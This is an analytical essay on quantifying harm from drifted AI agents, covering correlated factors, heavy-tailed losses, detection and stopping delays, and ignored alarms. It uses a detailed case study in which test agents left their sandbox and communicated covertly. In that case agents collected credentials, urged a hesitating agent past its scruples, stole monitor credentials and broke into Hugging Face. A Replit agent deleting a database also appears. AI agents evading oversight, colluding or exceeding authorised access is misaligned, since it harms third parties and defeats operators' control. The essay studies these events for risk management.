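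Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause new problems if its actions have already had effects outside the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a restored agent may repeat actions that outside services have already carried out, and cites tests in which this led to double payments. One system it reviews, Planarian, records a compensating action for every remote change and runs these actions during a rollback. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds, so it can lower k but can't undo the disclosure of data.

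The agent itself also needs repair. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) compared two ways of undoing a change to an agent's instructions. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original behaviour, within the normal variation between runs. When the researchers hid the old instructions and asked a model to write an undo, the original behaviour did not return. They tested only three closely related rewrites. Restoring the instructions may not be enough if the agent has since built up memories, as in Tallam's experiment, so an operator who wants to reverse drift needs dated copies of both the instructions and the memory from before the drift began.

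## When does multiplying average values give the wrong answer?

The harm formula multiplies one average for each factor, which is safe only if the factors vary independently. With just two factors, it is enough that they are uncorrelated, so that episodes with a high value of one don't tend to have a high or low value of the other. If they are correlated, the size of the error follows from the definition of correlation:

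true average = product of the averages × (1 + ρ × V₁ × V₂)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation, from −1 to 1, and V₁ and V₂ are each factor's standard deviation divided by its mean. Suppose a drifted agent takes 10 harmful actions an hour for 3.8 hours in half of its episodes, and 30 an hour for 11.4 hours in the other half. The averages are 20 an hour and 7.6 hours, as in the running example, and their product is 152 harmful actions. The true average is 190 harmful actions per episode. If the busier episodes were the shorter ones, it would be 114.

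The error here is only 25% because neither factor varies much. If each factor's standard deviation were three times its mean, a correlation of 0.5 would make the true average 5.5 times the product of the means.

### Which factors might move together

We might expect the most harmful drift to be the hardest to see. An agent that can both pay invoices and edit the ledger can do more damage than one that only pays, and its errors may leave fewer traces. Human fraud is a partial analogy. According to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026*, median losses from frauds by owners and executives were more than nine times those from frauds by employees. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* attributes the many cases in accounting and operations to those departments' broad access to assets and financial records.

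The same fraud data show little sign that long-running schemes also do more damage per month. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* gives a median loss of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted over five years, 28 times as much. If typical durations in the two groups were three months and seven years, a constant monthly loss would produce the same ratio.

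Other factors tend to fall as one another rise, which makes the product of their averages too high. In the earlier table of detection delays, the smallest rise in the harmful share took 59 hours to detect and the largest took 31 minutes. If the three sizes of rise in that table are equally common, the average rise is 4.2 percentage points and the average delay is about 22 hours. At 1,000 actions an hour, multiplying these averages gives about 900 harmful actions before the alarm, which is about six times the true average of 153.

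Adding up separately measured harms can also overstate the total. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) added four kinds of hazard to agents' test tasks. The drops in task completion rate from each hazard alone add up to 67.3 percentage points, but all four together lowered the rate by 38.2 points, apparently because different hazards often broke the same tasks.

Sometimes it is unclear whether multiplying averages gives an answer that is too high or too low. Srivastava and Sah assume in their formula that the level of automation doesn't affect how often a system fails. They acknowledge that highly automated systems may fail less often because they get more testing, or more often because they handle more decisions and meet more unusual cases. The two also suspect that heavy automation at Knight Capital discouraged testing before the faulty release.

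An operator can avoid much of the error by sorting episodes into kinds, calculating the harm for each kind, and then averaging the results. For the three sizes of drift above, this gives the correct 153. The operator has to guess how common each kind is, but the method makes that guess explicit.

### A simulation in which everything gets worse at once

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 episodes in which a customer-service agent took 12 consequential steps. In a random 3% of episodes, an attack changed three factors together:

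| Factor | Normal episode | Triggered episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of financial harm per step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Share of the harm that staff can recover | 85% | 25% |
| Reach of each action | 1 | 2.5 |

A small share of harmful actions were irreversible transfers, typically of about $80,000. These also became more likely during an attack.

Multiplying the average values of the factors gave an expected loss of $838 per episode, but the true average in the simulation was $1,775, 2.1 times as much. The error was far larger for rare, severe losses. One episode in a thousand lost more than $373,084, about 210 times the true average. Triggered episodes made up 98% of the worst 1%.

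With the settings in the table, the expected loss from ordinary, partly recoverable harm is proportional to 0.004 × 0.15 × 1, or 0.0006, for a normal step. For a step in a triggered episode, it is proportional to 0.18 × 0.75 × 2.5, or 0.3375, which is more than 560 times as much. The 3% of episodes that are triggered therefore account for about 95% of this kind of harm, and an average over all episodes describes neither group well.

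Nagaraj and Lee chose all these values for illustration, and the trigger is an attacker rather than drift. They also built the joint change into the model, so the simulation shows how large the error can be when factors move together but doesn't measure how often they do. Drift might produce only part of this pattern. An agent that starts to allow itself more could take more harmful actions and also use access it had left unused, which would raise the harmful share and the reach together. But unlike an attacker, it would have no particular reason to suppress logs.

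### A few very long episodes

Averages can mislead even when the factors are independent, because a single factor may vary too widely for its average to be useful. Suppose 90% of drift episodes last 8 hours and the other 10%, which the monitor misses, last 60 days. The mean exposure window is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1,440, or about 151 hours. No episode lasts close to 151 hours, and the missed episodes account for 95% of the total exposure time.

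At the running example's cost of $576 an hour, a short episode costs about $4,600 and a long one about $829,000. The long one would cost more than this estimate, because many undo windows would close within the 60 days. Halving the length of the short episodes lowers the mean by only 2%, while finding the long ones after 30 days lowers it by 48%. Responding faster to alarms therefore helps much less here than adding a second, different check that catches what the first one misses.

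An operator may not see the problem in its own records. With four episodes a year, a given year has a 66% chance of containing no long episode. In such a year, the recorded mean is 8 hours, which is 19 times too low. To reduce the typical sampling error of the mean to 20%, the operator would need about 200 episodes, or 50 years of records.

Engineers who study outages face the same problem. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) suggests asking whether most of an organisation's outage impact comes from many short incidents or a few long ones. In the second case, the post infers that durations follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are relatively common, and that the average of past incidents may be a poor estimate of the true mean. The average in the invented example above is nearly as unreliable, even though that example has only two possible durations and no power law.

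In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on site reliability engineering, Davidovič used simulations to test whether companies could detect an improvement from their mean repair times. The simulated improvement always worked, but the measured mean still got worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of simulations for three companies, according to Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*. Davidovič concludes that such averages are poorly suited to decisions and to tracking trends. In *Measuring Incident Duration*, jabenninghoff, who has experience with security incidents, considers it a mistake to stop measuring incidents altogether, and investigates how large a sample is needed to detect a change. For drift, the required sample may be larger than most operators will ever have, unless they deliberately create test episodes.

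### Rare, very costly actions

The severity of individual actions can vary even more than delays. Analysts often describe losses with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Sigma is the standard deviation of that logarithm. The mean is then:

mean = median × e^(sigma²/2)

If the cost of a harmful action is lognormally distributed with a median of $100 and a sigma of 2.5, the mean is about $2,280. About 89% of harmful actions cost less than the mean. The most expensive 1%, each above about $33,500, account for 57% of the total cost.

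A short record of incidents will usually lack those cases. A record of 20 incidents has an 82% chance of containing none from the costliest 1%, and its expected average is then about $990, less than half the true mean. If the $500 severity in the running example came from such a record, the true severity would be about $1,150, and the expected harm of an episode would rise from $4,400 to about $10,000.

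Fitting a lognormal curve to the small incidents doesn't fully solve the problem, because the mean depends heavily on sigma. With the same $100 median, a sigma of 2 gives a mean of about $740 and a sigma of 3 gives $9,000. Twenty incidents are too few to distinguish reliably between these values, and the largest losses may not follow the same curve as the small ones.

A sigma of 2.5 is high but not absurd. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* reported an average loss of $1.7 million per case and a median of $145,000. For the 2026 edition, Dean Dorton's *ACFE's 2026 Report to the Nations Highlights Ongoing Fraud Risks for Organizations* gives 2,402 cases, total losses of over $3.4 billion and a median of $104,000. That implies a mean of at least $1.4 million, about 14 times the median. If the losses were lognormal, sigma would be about 2.2 in the 2024 edition and 2.3 in the 2026 edition. Each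 loss covers a whole fraud scheme, so it corresponds to the harm of an episode rather than the severity of one action, and part of the spread comes from differences in how long the schemes lasted.

Losses relevant to AI agents may range even more widely. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses past incidents to calibrate a model for insuring agents. The losses range from $5,000 for a court filing with invented citations to $2.3 billion for a cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare. Most of the large cases didn't involve AI agents, so they indicate what a failure in such systems can cost rather than what agents have cost so far.

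### When harm grows faster than the delay

Some harm, such as the lost sales from wrongly suspended accounts, grows with the square of the exposure window. In that case, the operator can't calculate the expected harm from the mean delay alone, even if the mean is known exactly. The average of T² is (1 + V²) times the square of the average T, where V is again the standard deviation divided by the mean.

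| Pattern of exposure windows | True harm, as a multiple of the estimate from the mean |
|---|---|
| Always the same length | 1 |
| Evenly spread from zero to a maximum | 1.3 |
| Exponential | 2 |
| 90% at 8 hours, 10% at 60 days | 9.1 |

Periodic reviews produce an evenly spread window if the agent stops as soon as the drift is found. The window is exponential when the chance of discovery in the next hour stays the same however long the drift has lasted. This might describe an agent whose errors are discovered only through occasional customer complaints.

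The doubling applies only to the part of the harm that grows with the square of the exposure window. In the earlier example of lasting damage, most of the loss came from the 24-hour recovery time. If the exposure window were exponentially distributed with the same mean of 7.6 hours, the total loss would rise from about $4,200 to $4,800. With a two-hour recovery, it would rise by about two-thirds.

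If harm levels off, multiplying averages overestimates it instead. Suppose the harm from an episode stops growing after 100 hours, perhaps because the agent has emptied the account it was paying from. Calculating harm from the mean window of 151 hours would then give 100 hours' worth, but the true average across the mix of short and long episodes is 17 hours' worth.

### Can a rough product still rank deployments?

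A defender of the formula can accept all of this and reply that an exact figure is unnecessary. A rough product may still show which of a company's agents needs attention first, and a missing value shows what the company has failed to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this view. It multiplies four factors for agents to show that two of them are governance choices, and it calls the result a conceptual model, not an empirically calibrated law. Simple scores serve a similar purpose. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates agents from 1 to 10 for the worst harm they could do and from 1 to 5 for autonomy, and also uses a weighted count of their tools.

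The argument about missing data seems right. A company may know its agents' action rate to within 10% and have no idea how long drift would go undetected, and writing out the product makes that gap hard to ignore. The argument about ranking is weaker. The US Department of Homeland Security once used a similar formula, multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence to compare terrorism risks. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations among its components. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, add that these correlations can reverse the rankings, and that one small counterexample disproves the general claim that the formula ranks risks correctly.

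Multiplying averages can make the more harmful of two agents look safer. For example, agent A always takes 20 harmful actions an hour for 7 hours, a total of 140. Agent B takes 5 an hour for 2 hours in half of its episodes and 25 an hour for 12 hours in the other half. B's averages are 15 an hour and 7 hours, and their product is 105, so B appears safer than A. But B actually takes 10 harmful actions in half of its episodes and 300 in the other half, an average of 155, so it does more harm than A.

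A counterexample shows only that the ranking can fail. The ranking is correct if the product is wrong by the same factor for every agent, which is plausible for agents that do similar work under the same monitor. It is also correct if the gap between two agents' products is larger than any plausible difference in their errors. For example, if correlation can make an agent's harm one to six times its product, an agent whose product is ten times another's is still more harmful. A 30% gap, like the one between A and B, is only weak evidence of which agent is worse.

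The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) similarly found that the three factors are suitable for breaking risk into parts, but that multiplying them is inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, because the factors depend on each other and attackers adapt to defences. It judged the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. Even mature assessments of these natural hazards are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10.

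Drift probably falls between floods and terrorism in how much it adapts to defenses. Most drifted agents don't look for ways around the monitor, although some might learn to. But the operator's choices can also cause one factor to change with another. In the council's flood example, better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which raises the damage when a levee fails. A company that improves its monitoring may likewise feel safe enough to raise its agents' payment limits. The detection delay then falls while the severity rises, so an estimate that changes only the delay overstates the benefit.

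### Expected loss and the worst cases

Even a correct average may be the wrong basis for a decision. Suppose one company faces the earlier mix of short and long episodes, with an expected harm of about $87,000 an episode, and another faces episodes that all cost exactly $87,000. If each has $500,000 in reserve, the second can pay for any single episode, but one in ten of the first company's episodes would bankrupt it. Knight Capital's faulty release nearly exhausted its capital, and another company later acquired the firm. An expected annual loss would have been little help in judging whether Knight could survive such a day.

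Banks budget for expected losses and hold capital against much larger ones. They use two common measures of these rare, large losses. Value at risk at 99% is the loss that only one case in a hundred exceeds. Expected shortfall is the average loss within that worst 1%. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation without safeguards, value at risk was about $17,000 and expected shortfall about $166,000. The worst 1% of episodes therefore contributed about $1,660 of the $1,775 expected loss.

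Value at risk and expected shortfall can lead to opposite decisions. Nagaraj and Lee set a limit of $2,500 and gradually added human review and better reversal. Value at risk eventually fell below the limit, but expected shortfall never did, because the safeguards made irreversible transfers rarer without reducing the loss from each one. A company that checked only value at risk would have approved the agent.

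They argue that when irreversible harm is large enough, only prevention works, for example removing the agent's permission to make such transfers. Their proof assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action, and they acknowledge that their argument weakens if review sometimes can. Holding large transfers for approval would therefore also help, to the extent that reviewers catch the bad ones.

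Sharing a model among agents can make extreme losses more likely without changing the average loss. In the same simulation, the expected loss was $59 per agent, but a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. With 256 independent agents, the reserve fell to $153 each, because good results in some offset bad results in others. With 256 agents on one shared model, it was $782 each. Similarly, if the ten copies of an agent in the earlier annual calculation drift together, the company faces the whole loss at once.

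The number of episodes also affects how well the expected annual total predicts the actual one. With review alone, the simulated agent still had about a 0.066% chance per session of an irreversible catastrophe, which amounts to about 660 catastrophes over a million sessions a year. If the sessions fail independently, the actual total should be close to that. A company with four drift episodes a year has too few for the results to average out, so its actual total could be far from the expected one.

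## What do recorded incidents show about each factor?

None of the incidents below is a clear case of drift in a deployed agent. Knight Capital's trading software had no aims that could change. The OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were still being tested in July 2026. The Replit agent that deleted a customer's database seems to have made a single bad decision. But each case provides real values for some of the factors that have invented values in the running example.

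| Incident | Rate | Exposure window | Loss | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About $9.8 million a minute | 45 minutes | $440 million | Unknown; the figure is the realised loss |
| Hugging Face's systems, July 2026 | At least 163 actions an hour | 108 hours from the first recovered action to the last | Five customer datasets, four private code repositories, many credentials | Staff replaced credentials and rebuilt servers, but couldn't take back copied data |
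| OpenAI's own systems, July 19, 2026 | Unknown | At least 5.6 hours after the alarm | 956 stored secrets, control of a group of servers | Staff removed the agents' accounts and rebuilt the servers |
| Replit | One deletion | The deletion itself | A production database | The customer recovered his data from a saved state |

### Knight Capital and the price of a minute

Knight's faulty release contained a configuration error that reactivated old, unused code. The loss of about $9.8 million a minute is the product of action rate, harmful share and severity, but the three can't be separated using the total alone, since a million small bad trades could lose as much as a thousand large ones. The loss rate is equivalent to $587 million an hour, about a million times the $576 in the running example.

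The earlier estimate that stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to $49 million assumes that money was lost at a steady rate. If the rate of loss instead climbed steadily from zero, the loss in the first five minutes would have been (5/45)², or 1/81, of the total, which is $5.4 million. If a third of the total was lost in the first five minutes, that loss would have been $147 million.

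Srivastava and Sah base their higher estimate of $74 million on three inputs:

1. The chance that a failure leads to harm is 0.9, the same number as their estimate of Knight's level of automation.
2. The most Knight could have lost is $500 million, which is also an estimate.
3. The chance that the release fails is 0.98. They calculate this from the loss itself, by choosing the value that makes the product of all three equal $440 million.

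They then replace the 0.9 with 0.15 to represent better oversight. Because the third input is set so that the original product equals $440 million, the $500 million cancels, and the new estimate is $440 million × 0.15/0.9, or about $73 million. The reduction depends only on the assumption that better oversight cuts the chance of harm to a sixth of its original value. At a steady rate of loss, stopping after 7.5 minutes would give the same figure.

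Srivastava and Sah also conclude from the 0.98 that the chance of failure was the dominant risk at Knight, but the same calculation with a maximum loss of $1 billion gives 0.49. One failed release is also not enough to estimate how often such releases fail.

If Knight could lose no more than $500 million, as assumed, it would have reached that limit after 51 minutes. With a two-hour stopping delay, as in the running example, the stop would have come too late to prevent any of the loss.

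### From a message board to Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they instead left each other messages on a shared software server, reached the internet and eventually broke into Hugging Face. The main dates come from that account and the longer technical report OpenAI published with it.

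| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes the first known unplanned file to the shared server |
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time, one internal team notices the messages and some of the internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
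| July 5 | After the server fails, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes it offline |
| July 8 | With the server rebuilt and testing under way again, agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs |
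| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour, so a large part of the case counts as misalignment that was present from the start. In the part that looks more like drift, agents adopted goals from each other's messages, and some set aside their assigned task to collect access and passwords for the group. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to a real outside company, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

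### How many actions, and how many did harm?

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The earliest was at 02:28 on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The true rate was probably higher, because the investigators worked from logs on a single outside machine the agents had used as a base.

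The rate also depends on what counts as an action. The investigators grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, which is 58 an hour. Counting messages between agents gives a higher rate. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages in total (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). If the agents sent all of them between the afternoon of July 8, when they restarted the message board, and the end of July 13, they averaged about 550 an hour. Each message changed a shared server, so it fits the definition of a consequential action, though most messages probably did little harm by themselves.

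About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, and they joined gradually, so an average does not show how the attack grew. If the number of active agents rose steadily from zero and each acted at the same pace, a quarter of the actions would fall in the first half of the 108 hours. Stopping the agents after 54 hours would then have prevented about 13,200 of the 17,600 actions.

Most of the recovered actions failed, according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026). The failed attempts still contributed to the harm, because each one ruled out a path until the agents found one that worked. An analyst who treated them as harmless could set the harmful share below one half, but that would leave out their contribution. In a break-in, a few successes cause most of the harm, and a high action rate makes those successes more likely.

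Suppose one attempt in 5,000 opens a way in. An attacker who makes 17,600 attempts over 108 hours has a 97% chance of at least one success. At 20 attempts an hour, the attacker would make about 2,160 attempts in the same period and have a 35% chance. The probability of at least one harmful action is more informative here than the expected count, because further ways in may add little once an agent is inside. For wrong payments, the expected count is more informative.

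Severity also rose during the attack. The agents went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's servers to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A daily review that always recognised such an attack would have had about a 54% chance of falling within those 13 hours. Nearly half the time, it would have come after the agents had gained that control, even though the average wait of 12 hours is short compared with an exposure window of several days.

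The harmful share varied greatly from task to task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also took part more often. An operator who measures the harmful share on routine work could badly underestimate it for an agent that has a large reasoning budget and gets stuck on a task it can't solve.

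The surrounding software mattered even more. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and they concern one kind of misbehaviour. Still, a harmful share from a stripped-down test can't be assumed to hold for a deployed agent, even one with identical weights.

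### When did detection begin and end?

The detection delay in this case could be from zero to 90 days. The table lists the number of calendar days from each possible onset to each possible alarm.

| Onset | Late-May sighting | June 27 alert | July 5 incident | July 19 alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unplanned file, April 20 | 36 | 68 | 76 | 90 |
| First message, May 12 | 14 | 46 | 54 | 68 |
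| First internet access, May 26 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 54 |
| Renewed internet access, July 8 | – | – | – | 11 |
| First access to Hugging Face's data, July 11 | – | – | – | 8 |

Which row to use depends on the question. Someone studying how the agents' behaviour changed would start from April or May. July 11 is more useful for assessing the damage to Hugging Face, because a note asking for a missing file does almost no harm. Multiplying the 68 days since the first message by the July action rate gives about 266,000 actions, 15 times as many as the investigators recovered.

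The alarm is defined here as the signal that leads to discovery, which points to July 19. The earlier signals were missed opportunities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists two of them, the sighting in late May and the alert of June 27. The team that saw the messages in May had most of the relevant facts, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know that the message board existed or what it meant. More inspection would not have helped with that, because the problem was getting an observation from one team to another.

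Hugging Face noticed much sooner than OpenAI did. The agents first extracted data from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on July 11, and the last recovered action came 57.6 hours (2.4 days) later. That period includes both Hugging Face's detection delay and the time it took to stop the intrusion. OpenAI's alert came 8.3 days after the first extraction.

Measured from OpenAI's alarm, the stopping delay at Hugging Face is therefore minus 5.9 days. OpenAI's monitoring did not limit the damage there, because Hugging Face had already stopped it. Using OpenAI's 8.3 days as the exposure window would overestimate the window by a factor of about 3.5. When an agent acts on other people's systems, someone other than its operator may stop it first and end the exposure window.

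The July 19 alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, where agents had continued after July 13. OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the alert might never have come. OpenAI might still have found out, because Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's server.

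Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a language model sorts the company's security signals and how a combination of those signals revealed the attack. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that part of the detection delay was the time it took to reach a person, although the disclosure doesn't separate this from the time automated detection took.

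These delays may be longer than they would be for a deployed agent, because OpenAI ran the tests without the automatic reviewer it offers customers. The reviewer is a second model that checks risky steps before the agent carries them out. OpenAI later applied it to runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but that alone doesn't establish how long detection would have taken.

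### Alarms that didn't stop the agents

The running example assumes that every alarm leads to a stop. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the security test and learned that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. They had the authority and the technical means to end the test but advised that it wasn't necessary. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so the responders may have taken the alert for normal activity.

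A simple extension of the formula shows what ignored alarms cost. Suppose each alarm leads to a stop with probability q, and after an ignored alarm the monitor starts again from zero. On average, it takes 1/q alarms to stop the agent, so the expected exposure window is:

T = Td/q + Ts

In the running example, if staff act on every alarm (q = 1), the window is 7.6 hours and the expected harm is $4,400. If they act on only half, the window grows to 13.2 hours and the expected harm to about $7,600. OpenAI had four signals, in late May and on June 27, July 5 and July 19, and only the last led to a lasting stop. In the running example, a q of one quarter would raise the window to 24.4 hours and the expected harm to about $14,000. Four signals from one incident are far too few to estimate q, but they show that it can be well below 1 even at a company with a large security staff.

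The stop on July 5 failed for another reason. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on July 8. The rebuild had erased the old message board but hadn't changed the model, which had been in training while the board and internet access existed. A stop on June 27 might have failed in the same way if testing had resumed soon afterwards.

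On July 19, agents did measurable damage after the alert but before responders acted. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Agents read 956 stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised it. They had full control of an underlying machine after almost four hours, and they created another administrator account after 4 hours and 45 minutes. Faster detection would have had little effect on these losses, because the monitoring tool had already raised the alert when they occurred.

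The end of the exposure window is also uncertain. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the model family. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, then found and shut down one more version on July 29. The agents may have done no harm in those last days, but an operator who ends the window at the first shutdown command would miss any copy that the command didn't reach.

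A wider set of incidents suggests that stopping an AI system is unusual. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm under rules fixed in advance. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept involved no stop.

That figure isn't an estimate of 1 − q, because it counts incidents rather than alarms, and in some incidents there may have been nothing left to stop, as when an agent deletes a database in one step. The cases where someone could have intervened but didn't are more useful to operators. In those cases, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for harms to information, money or society, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents.

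OpenAI's decision of June 27 fits neither group well. The staff could have stopped the test but didn't recognise that they should. Perez's theory allows for this because it treats the evidence that justifies a stop and the power to carry it out as separate requirements. He illustrates the difference with an accident near Boston in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator without pressing the marked stop button beside it.

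Staff may also hesitate because a stop can be disruptive. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until July 1. An operator who can only stop every copy of an agent faces a similar choice at each alarm. If the operator could pause a single copy or withdraw one permission, acting on a doubtful alarm would be much less disruptive, and q would probably rise.

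### What could people undo?

Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. On July 13, agents changed a private code repository and proposed the change for wider use, but the proposal was closed without taking effect. All of this counts as reversible harm in the formula, with repair cost k.

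The agents accessed five customer datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and placed some private evaluation data in a public dataset. Staff can delete the public copy, but they can't be sure that nobody downloaded it first.

Credential theft is partly reversible. Nobody can make a thief forget a password, but the owner can prevent harm by replacing it before someone uses it. On July 13, agents obtained a key that let them create administrator credentials on OpenAI's server. On July 19, agents running a different model found the key in material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI could have prevented this by replacing the key during those six days, but it didn't yet know about the theft.

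The formula includes a repair cost for each harmful action, but the Hugging Face case shows how this can underestimate the total. The company replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity. If agents steal 100 of 10,000 credentials and nobody can tell which, the operator has to replace all 10,000, which costs 100 times as much as replacing only the stolen ones. Better logs can therefore save money by identifying the harmful actions, even if they don't speed up detection.

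Hugging Face used language models to analyse logs of more than 17,000 events and reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process real attack commands, so it switched to an openly available model on its own computers. An operator can avoid the delay of switching by choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

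OpenAI's repairs were also extensive. In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The responders then rebuilt the compromised servers and the database behind them. Removing an account takes seconds once it is found, so finding the accounts probably took most of the effort.

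### Slow changes that nobody was looking for

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training runs for signs of the same behaviour. In one of the runs that led to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had also become more common during training.

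In the formula, the harmful share hardly changed, but the average severity rose. A monitor that only counts actions would miss this, just as it would miss the effect of a raised payment limit. If 1% of an agent's unwanted actions are serious and cost $5,000 each, and the rest cost $50 each, the average cost is about $100. If the serious share rises to 10%, the average rises to $545, even though the number of unwanted actions stays the same.

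Weighting each action by its estimated severity would reveal the change, provided someone has decided in advance which actions are serious. OpenAI improved its search after it knew what the agents had done, whereas a monitor running in May would have had to recognise the behaviour without that knowledge. The records can therefore show that the change was visible in principle, but not how soon an ordinary monitor would have caught it.

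### What is missing from the record

OpenAI's investigation also found that on May 26, agents in an unrelated research run had used publicly exposed credentials to create a project on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July intrusion. The link between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face emerged only on July 20, so the May incident may well have gone unrecognised for at least 55 days, and it might never have been discovered without the larger July incident. Axios notes that in the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

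An invented example shows how much undiscovered episodes can distort recorded delays. Suppose 100 drift episodes all began 60 days ago, and the time to discovery is exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days. The figures below are expected values.

1. By today, operators have discovered 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, of the episodes.
2. The average delay among those 63 is 25 days.
3. The other 37 are still running. In an exponential distribution, the expected remaining wait doesn't depend on the time already passed, so they will take another 60 days on average, or 120 in total.
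4. The average over all 100 is 60 days, more than twice the recorded figure.

Waiting longer before compiling the record reduces the error. After 180 days, operators would have found about 95 of the 100 episodes, with an average detection delay of about 51 days. Any episodes that leave no trace would still be missing from the average, however long the wait.

Very short episodes are also missing from the public record, because an agent that someone switches off after five minutes rarely gets a report. These may outnumber the missing long episodes, but the long ones add more to the total time that drifted agents spend acting, as in the earlier mix of 8-hour and 60-day episodes.

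Severity estimates from recorded incidents are probably too high, because large losses attract more reports than small ones. Knight became a standard example because it lost $440 million in under an hour, and a release that lost $4,000 would have attracted no attention. An analyst who takes both severity and detection delay from famous incidents therefore multiplies a figure that is probably too high by one that is probably too low. The two errors could partly cancel, but they won't necessarily do so.

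Undiscovered episodes affect the frequency estimate most directly, since each one lowers the count. An operator can partly correct for this by planting harmless test episodes and recording how many its staff find. If they find 12 out of 20, and real episodes are about as easy to find, six discovered episodes a year suggest about ten in total. Real drift is probably harder to find than a designed test, so the true total is probably higher than ten.

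## Which factor dominates as agents speed up?

If harm is the product of action rate, delay, severity and irreversible share, a 1% rise in any of them raises harm by 1%. The running example also includes repair costs, and there a 1% rise in the irreversible share f raises harm by only 0.13%, because most of the cost is repair. These percentages are of little use for judging faster agents, because they assume that one factor changes while the others stay constant.

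Speeding up an agent changes several factors at once. The monitor has more actions to inspect each hour, so it can raise an alarm sooner, but the person who reads the alert takes as long as before. A factor can therefore come to dominate by growing faster than the others, by staying the same while they shrink, or by making them irrelevant.

### Evidence time and fixed delay

Part of the exposure window is the time needed to gather evidence. In the running example, the alarm rule needs n = 563 inspected actions. If the operator inspects a fraction φ of the agent's r actions an hour, that takes n/(φr) hours. The rest of the window is the fixed delay, which doesn't shrink when the agent acts faster. In the example, this is the two-hour stopping delay Ts. Multiplying both parts by r × p, the number of harmful actions an hour, gives:

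harmful actions = p × n/φ + p × r × Ts

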